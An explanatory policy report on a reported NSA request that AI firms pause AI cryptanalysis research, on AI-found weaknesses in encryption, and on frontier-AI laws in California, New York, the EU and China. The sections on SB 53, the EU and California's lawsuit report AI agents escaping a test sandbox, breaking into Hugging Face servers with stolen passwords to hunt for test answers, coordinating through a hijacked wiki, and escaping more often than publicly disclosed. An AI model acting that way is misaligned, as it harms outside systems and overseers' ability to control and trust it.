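In autumn 2026 the NSA reportedly asked leading AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption. Officials had previously asked developers to delay a model, limit its customers or repair its safeguards, but this request concerned what the companies' own researchers could study. The NSA has published no such request, and most accounts of it come from unnamed sources, though the government and the companies have confirmed the discoveries that led to it.

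### What it means to weaken an encryption scheme

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, in which each user has two keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. The keys are linked by a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes, the calculation is multiplying two huge prime numbers, and reversing it means recovering them from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. Similar mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its maker.

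Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed. A scheme becomes weaker when someone finds a way to recover the private key or forge a signature in fewer steps than people thought necessary.

How much this matters depends on how many steps remain. Suppose a scheme should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break. Under President Biden's 2023 order, companies had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ steps per second. A cluster of that size would need about 100 billion years to break the scheme. If a new method cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, many cryptographers would call the scheme broken, but the cluster would still need 400 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps, it would finish in under four hours.

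### Why replacing encryption takes years

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes. Nobody is known to have built one, but NIST has already published standards for post-quantum schemes, which use different mathematics that should resist such a machine. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

Switching to post-quantum schemes is slow because both ends of a connection have to support the new scheme. A bank has to find every place where it uses the old scheme, including cash machines and software from suppliers that may no longer exist. Some devices have chips that can't be updated. The new schemes also take up more space. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, so it may not fit into a system designed for the smaller signature.

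In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the security researcher Christopher Soghoian warns that a rushed change could itself take important systems down. He compares it to the Year 2000 computer upgrades, but without the years of planning and testing.

Waiting is dangerous too, because spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the NSA warned that adversaries are already doing this. A software patch protects a computer once it is installed, but new encryption does not protect messages that were already copied.

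### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, released on 28 July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

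Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 would therefore make it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

The model also sped up a known attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the shortened version has seven rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher with the same key length has ten. Neither result affected any system in use.

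Publication was an easy decision because no customer depended on HAWK and NIST learned of the weakness before it could adopt the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was just choosing its new ones. The $100,000 price is less comforting, since any intelligence service with a comparable model could afford it.

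### From private warnings to a joint statement

The companies' later findings were harder to handle because they concerned cryptography that people already use. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report (VandeHei, 2026), the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

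The *New York Times* reported the request on 3 December. The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Google had also paused this research. One of its two sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

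In the first official statement, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency also told them to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, quotes a mathematician who called such a warning from the agency "quite rare".

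Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice. Officials did not name the weakened schemes, so outsiders tried to work out which they were. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than believed. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Two people told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the common form of RSA. These accounts are compatible, but no official has confirmed them.

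On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, confirming that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

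The two companies didn't mention a pause or a request for one. They publicly defended their research on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. If the press reports are right, they had already stopped the work by then.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and told the government | The government and the companies |
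| There is no immediate threat to the public | The government and the companies |
| The private warnings began in the summer | Unnamed sources |
| The NSA asked for a pause and a small supervised team | Unnamed sources |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their work | Unnamed sources |
| The findings weaken 256-bit elliptic curves | Outside experts' inferences and an unnamed source |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the request on the record. In a podcast released on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government had "correctly" reserved for itself the decision about how to do such work and who sees the results. His wording strongly suggests that officials had not left the matter to OpenAI, though he did not describe a specific request.

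Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency disputed the accounts of a pause on 8 December. Its statement that it isn't slowing AI doesn't rule out a narrower request, because three companies could stop one line of mathematics while their models kept improving at everything else. Several news organisations have reported the request from their own sources, so it probably happened in some form, but its exact terms are uncertain.

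### The rules the agency is considering

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has also shown AI companies proposed rules. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit how far commercial users could search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant findings first.

Reuters could not establish whether the rules would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). For now the pause is a request with no known legal force, though all three companies saw what happened to Anthropic's models in June.

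The proposed clearances would have a larger effect than the pause has had. The government generally grants clearances only to American citizens, and AI companies employ many foreign mathematicians. Reuters expects that companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American staff. One of its sources said some foreign cryptographers' work could be classified, which would bar them from reading it.

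The government probably could not classify such work at present. Under Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification since 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. A theorem that a company proves with its own money would normally fall outside that definition. Results from the small team described in the *Times* report might qualify if the team worked under an NSA contract.

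### Reports that officials rejected models

VandeHei makes the broader claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the critics who called the June framework compulsory in practice have a much stronger case, and the White House's claim that the companies alone make release decisions is false.

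The claim about close scrutiny has some support beyond the NSA's role under the June order. In August the agency's deputy director said on the record that it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Given that stated wish, its formal role and its secret procedures, the agency could easily be doing more than outsiders can observe.

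The claim about rejected models is much weaker. VandeHei does not name a model, a developer or a date, or describe his sources for it. He may partly mean cases that are already public. Officials forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June and got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which would be enough to count as "several" models pulled back, though none of them was rejected in secret.

"Rejected" could also mean either that officials told a developer not to release a model or that they sent back a test version with a list of faults, as any outside tester could. Only the first would amount to licensing. Secrecy makes evidence either way hard to find, because a developer that abandoned a model under pressure would have little reason to announce it. For now, it is reasonable to believe that the NSA sees more models than the public record shows, and to suspend judgement on whether it has stopped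 any.

VandeHei thinks the NSA's involvement looks like "smart, proactive thinking". That may be true of the encryption warning, where the public can see the result, but nobody can assess the rejections without knowing what officials found.

### The first dispute over cryptography research

The NSA had a similar argument with universities almost fifty years ago. Until the mid-1970s, governments did most serious cryptography in secret. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT published the first public-key schemes, and cryptography became a public field that the agency didn't control.

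In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its members might break arms-export law by presenting cryptography papers at a conference. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. Martin Hellman of Stanford went ahead that autumn and presented two students' work himself, because the university's lawyers thought a prosecution would put the students at greater risk than him.

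The government used a stronger power the next year. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device, and a group of inventors in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. Breaking an order was punishable by up to two years in prison. Both cases caused a public outcry, and officials lifted the orders within months.

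The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then tried negotiation. At his request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group of academics to look for a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review:

1. A researcher would send the NSA a cryptography paper before publication.
2. The agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted, and explain them as far as secrecy allowed.
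3. If the researcher disagreed, a five-member committee would give its opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list drawn up by the council.
4. The researcher could still publish whatever the agency or the committee advised.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that the NSA had not shown that open research did real harm, and that restraints would weaken the civilian cryptography that businesses and citizens increasingly needed. Other researchers feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory once everyone was used to it. Some submitted their papers, and others ignored the scheme.

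The agency asked for changes to only a few papers, and the arrangement faded during the 1980s as the field grew and spread abroad. Its limits were clear by 1989. Xerox withheld a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that year after the NSA objected, but John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, got a copy and posted it online.

The 1981 scheme was less restrictive than what the NSA reportedly wants now. Its terms were public, and it applied only to finished papers, so researchers could study anything. An author who disagreed with the NSA could get a second opinion from a committee with most of its members from outside the agency. The reported 2026 request would pause the research itself, and there is no public sign of an appeal process. A professor in 1981 also risked less by refusing than a company whose products the government can restrict.

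The academics' papers mostly proposed new codes or studied the strength of existing ones, and publishing them gave the public better protection. The AI companies, however, hold methods for attacking codes that billions of people use, so a committee from 1981 might well have advised them to keep those methods secret for a while.

### Holding back findings and stopping research

Separating publication from research clarifies much of the disagreement. The case for keeping the new methods secret for now is strong. Publishing an attack on a widely used cryptographic scheme would help criminals long before most users could protect themselves, and the 90 days usually allowed for fixing a software flaw before disclosure would be far too short. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure.

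Goldwasser opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Soghoian told Reuters much the same: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts say controls on research would hurt national security.

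Mathematical secrets have sometimes lasted a long time. IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers in 1974, strengthened its own cipher against it, and kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics didn't publish it until about 1990. But Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, devised a version of RSA in 1973, and researchers at MIT found it independently within four years. Far fewer people worked on cryptography then, and they worked without models that could attack a new scheme in 60 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic also found cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third group with similar models could find them too.

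One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this kind of research. This calculation is rough because the 90 days refer to models in general, and Chinese developers may not be working on cryptography at all. Still, a developer loses more time every week a pause continues, while rivals abroad have no reason to join it.

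The fear of theft is also the best argument for stopping the research. A thief can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out, and a small team is easier to guard than a whole company. This justifies a short pause while the companies tighten their security, which they say they have done. It is a much weaker reason for a long pause, because the companies would still have to protect the model's weights. Someone who stole them could have the model redo the research.

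A pause also stops researchers from testing the replacements. The government is telling everyone to adopt post-quantum schemes quickly, but one such scheme, HAWK, survived two years of expert review and then failed within days when a good model examined it. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have had far more scrutiny. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind them, and outside cryptographers found the results interesting but no threat to schemes in use. If either standard had a serious weakness, it would be best to find it before the world finished switching.

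The NSA's own research could fill part of the gap. The *Times* reported that the agency has spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards, but it closely guards the results. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so if it saw every new weakness first, it could exploit one before telling anyone. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses the companies found. Its conduct in December is some evidence of good faith, because the agency warned the public within months, and it can no longer use this attack on systems that switch. It could still read messages it has already collected.

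The most immediate problem for defenders is a lack of information. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. According to Soghoian, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and much of the software that has to change depends on volunteers. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell below $52,000 that week. The secrecy may also have protected less than intended, since Valsorda and any foreign intelligence service could infer the likely target from the NSA's own guidance.

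Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. Officials could do part of this by naming the weakened schemes without revealing how any attack works. Maintainers would then know which schemes to replace first, and attackers would learn little they could not already guess.

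## Laws in force in California, New York, the European Union and China

The NSA's request to pause cryptography research had no known legal force, but California, the European Union and China already apply binding rules to frontier models, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these rules require a company to document and disclose what it knows about a model's risks. Only China makes a company wait for an official answer before it opens a service to the public, and its officials mainly look for banned content.

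| Law | Whom it covers | Due before or at release | Who reads it | Power over a model thought unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and transparency report | The public; a state agency gets confidential summaries | None over release; the state can sue over broken duties |
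| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar documents, plus a disclosure to the state | The public and a new state office | None over release; the state can seek penalties |
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Notice to the Commission; a safety report under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
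| China's generative AI measures | Public services that could influence opinion, whatever their size | Security assessment and filing | Provincial and national internet regulators | Refusal of the filing; suspension of the service |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow.

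AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses the same computing threshold as President Biden's revoked order. The total includes computing used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in an ordinary system card posted at the same time as the model, so nobody outside the company has to read the summary first. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

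These duties apply to limited releases too. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by letting a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders would seem to count as deployment, while giving a model to CAISI for testing would not.

Some of the information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to these summaries or to incident reports. Starting in January 2027, the law requires an annual public report with anonymised information about incidents.

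SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release, but it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that promises in its framework not to release a type of model without a particular safeguard breaks the law if it releases one without that safeguard. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for the model's level of hacking ability. OpenAI interpreted the framework differently, and no penalty is publicly known.

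The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce rules that a company writes for itself. A vague promise is harder to break than a precise one, so the law gives developers a reason to be vague. They can also loosen a promise and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and a justification. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), which is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

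*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general approach because companies have most of the expertise and lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials evidence to check them. This argument is a good reason to start with disclosure, but checking the precautions requires someone with the staff and access to do it. The report itself says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

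SB 53 could give legal force to voluntary federal arrangements for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules if its standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law. The White House task force has already told AI companies to report incidents. If it put suitable standards in writing, California could make them enforceable against any developer that opted in, even though the federal government had no power to do so.

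### An attack below the reporting threshold

The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the models broke out of a sealed test environment and used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to enter the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets.

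SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said this attack did not meet the threshold.

This is because of the definition, which has four categories, three of which require actual harm. Two cover death or injury, one after a theft of weights and the other after a loss of control. The third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This category comes closest to what happened and arguably applied, but the state would have had to show both deception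 aimed at OpenAI and the increase in risk.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report incidents that made a critical harm more likely, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under that wording. SB 1047 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

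In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Lowering the reporting threshold would be fairly easy. Incidents like OpenAI's are most useful to officials as warnings, and a rule that requires reports only after deaths or enormous losses misses most of them. But if the threshold is too low, a small state office will have to sort through reports of every odd thing a model does in testing.

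### The ban that New York dropped

New York's lawmakers passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage.

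The developer would still have judged the risk itself and released the model without needing a licence. The state's attorney general could have sued later, arguing that the judgement was unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's approach and leaves out the ban. According to Morrison Foerster, it also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the result narrower and less punitive.

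Hochul had a point, because there is no agreed way to tell a reasonable catastrophic risk from an unreasonable one, and a company could have learned the answer only in court. But the ban was the only part of the bill that covered the decision to release a model. A developer that honestly reported that its new model could help an amateur shut down a power grid, and released it anyway, would have faced a lawsuit under the original bill. That developer complies with the final version unless its own framework ruled out the release.

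New York's law still requires developers to file disclosures with the state, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. They must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. New York's regulator also has stronger formal powers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write its own rules. The office could demand more detail than California does, though it would struggle to restore a ban that lawmakers had removed. Illinois has enacted a similar law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

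### Federal pressure on the states

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

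An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration needs Congress to override it or a court to strike it down. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. That case concerns discrimination by automated systems, so it has little to do with frontier models. A bipartisan draft bill released the same week would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. No federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act is publicly known, and both laws remain intact.

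The administration's objection to state "burdens" seems inconsistent with its own conduct that month, when it used a private letter to keep Claude Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks. California could not have done that under SB 53. A better federal argument is that developers shouldn't have to report the same incident under several slightly different definitions, though New York removed much of that problem by copying California's thresholds.

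### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' figure, so it covers more models. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies usually plan their computing long before a launch, so the Commission may learn about a model while it is still in training.

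Providers of these models have to evaluate them, manage the risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) explains. A code of practice from July 2025 supplies most of the detail. It names four kinds of risk that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
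- offensive hacking
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people

This is much closer to a test of security capabilities than anything in the Chinese rules. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model, normally by the time they release it. They also promise to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under their own written criteria. As in California, the company makes the judgement, but here the regulator gets a full report that the public doesn't see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

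The duties for new models began in August 2025, and models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the dates for frontier models.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the strongest formal powers over frontier models of any Western regulator. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the office can demand documents, test a model itself, require corrections, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, several hundred times the Californian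 maximum for a single violation.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate a model before release. A developer doesn't have to wait for an evaluation before launching, however. The Commission's power to recall a model is also somewhat indirect. Under Article 93 it "requests" that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Anthropic's June commitments to the US government had no comparable legal backing.

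The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU AI Act Newsletter reports guidance from the office that it will keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and use formal powers where those fail. Much of European practice therefore also consists of conversations between officials and developers. But the companies know what a refusal could lead to, because a published law sets out the powers and the maximum fines.

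The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most capable models got extra questions about their systemic-risk duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers, had found the office "very cooperative" until then. No fine or forced withdrawal of a frontier model had become public by early December.

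Incident reporting has produced more activity, though the reports are not public. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and outsiders can't tell whether the company complied without knowing the filing date.

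OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this, but that it might not cover future incidents. One likely gap is unreleased models, because most of the Act's duties begin when a provider puts a model on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post and wanted the AI Office to be more active.

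### China's filing before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have been in force since 15 August 2023. They have no computing or revenue threshold. Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this description to most public chatbots. Internal tools and research are exempt.

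The text of the measures is less strict than the practice. It refers to an older rule on recommendation algorithms, which lets a provider file up to ten working days after launch. Regulators have since built a separate filing for generative AI and expect companies to complete it before they open a service:

1. The company, or an outside firm it hires, tests the model and writes an assessment. It submits this with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and information about its training data.
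2. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, checks the documents and tries out the model.
3. The national office reviews the case. If it accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and the company displays a filing number.

By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. An app that uses another developer's approved model goes through a simpler local registration.

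Officials call this a filing rather than a licence, but a company that can't get a number can't properly open its service. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed the second, and that the process took months. Regulators have also ordered services that skipped the filing to stop, as in Chongqing in 2024. Under the measures, they can suspend a service that refuses to correct a serious problem and ask other agencies to block a foreign service.

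A technical document from February 2024 sets out what the assessment examines and lists 31 risks. Eight concern content the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the government, promotion of terrorism and obscenity, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy and inaccurate answers in specialised services. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

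The company must ask its model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary ones. Without this last requirement, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything.

None of this measures a security capability, such as finding an unknown flaw in a browser or breaking into a company network. The document tells providers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them. Some forbidden questions may cover subjects such as bomb-making, so the assessment does check a few safeguards. Even then, 95% would be a poor standard for dangerous technical help, because one lucky answer is enough for someone who wants a working exploit, though it is of little use to someone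 who wants a banned political essay.

DeepSeek runs a public chatbot in China and so comes under these rules, yet one of its models complied with nearly every malicious request in CAISI's jailbreak test. CAISI tested the model's weights without the Chinese service's filters, so the result doesn't show that the service would fail its assessment. It does suggest that a company can meet the regulator's filing requirements without making the underlying model hard to misuse.

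The measures leave an even larger gap for model weights. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company can publish a model's weights for users abroad without this review. The filing then protects only users of the Chinese service.

China's system is still the closest existing case of mandatory pre-release review. Officials examine a service before the public can use it, and a company that launches without their acceptance risks being shut down. The EU examines more relevant dangers but lets the company release first. China's experience is useful evidence that a state can process hundreds of reviews a year by sharing the work among provincial offices. It is little evidence of how long a serious test of hacking or biological skills would take, since reading 1,000 chatbot answers is much easier than attacking a simulated network.

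### California's suit against OpenAI

California can also act after an incident under laws that long predate frontier AI. The state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

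The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than SB 53. Unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models, and that the testing itself endangers anyone with a computer on the internet.

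According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models and missed signs weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The company has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 cases. The gap supports the state's claim that outsiders can't rely on what the company chooses to publish, though it doesn't prove deception, since some incidents may have been trivial.

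OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta did report models escaping their tests, so the complaint is fair, but it is a weak legal defence because a practice can be unsafe even if competitors share it. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state. Bonta says the company "thwarted" his investigation and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material.

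The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two would owe $400,000 together, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways. A California appeals court counted individual communications in a case about misleading advertising for pelvic mesh implants, and upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson. The state is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations.

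The court order Bonta wants could matter more than the money. It would make OpenAI change its practices, which might mean keeping dangerous tests off the internet or monitoring agents around the clock. California has used nuisance law ambitiously before. In 2019, former makers of lead paint agreed to pay $305 million after courts held them responsible for a hazard in people's homes. OpenAI can reply that it has already fixed its test environment, so there is no continuing nuisance to remove. Against this, the state points to the other incidents listed in the complaint, including attacks on code databases and on a foreign government's health records.

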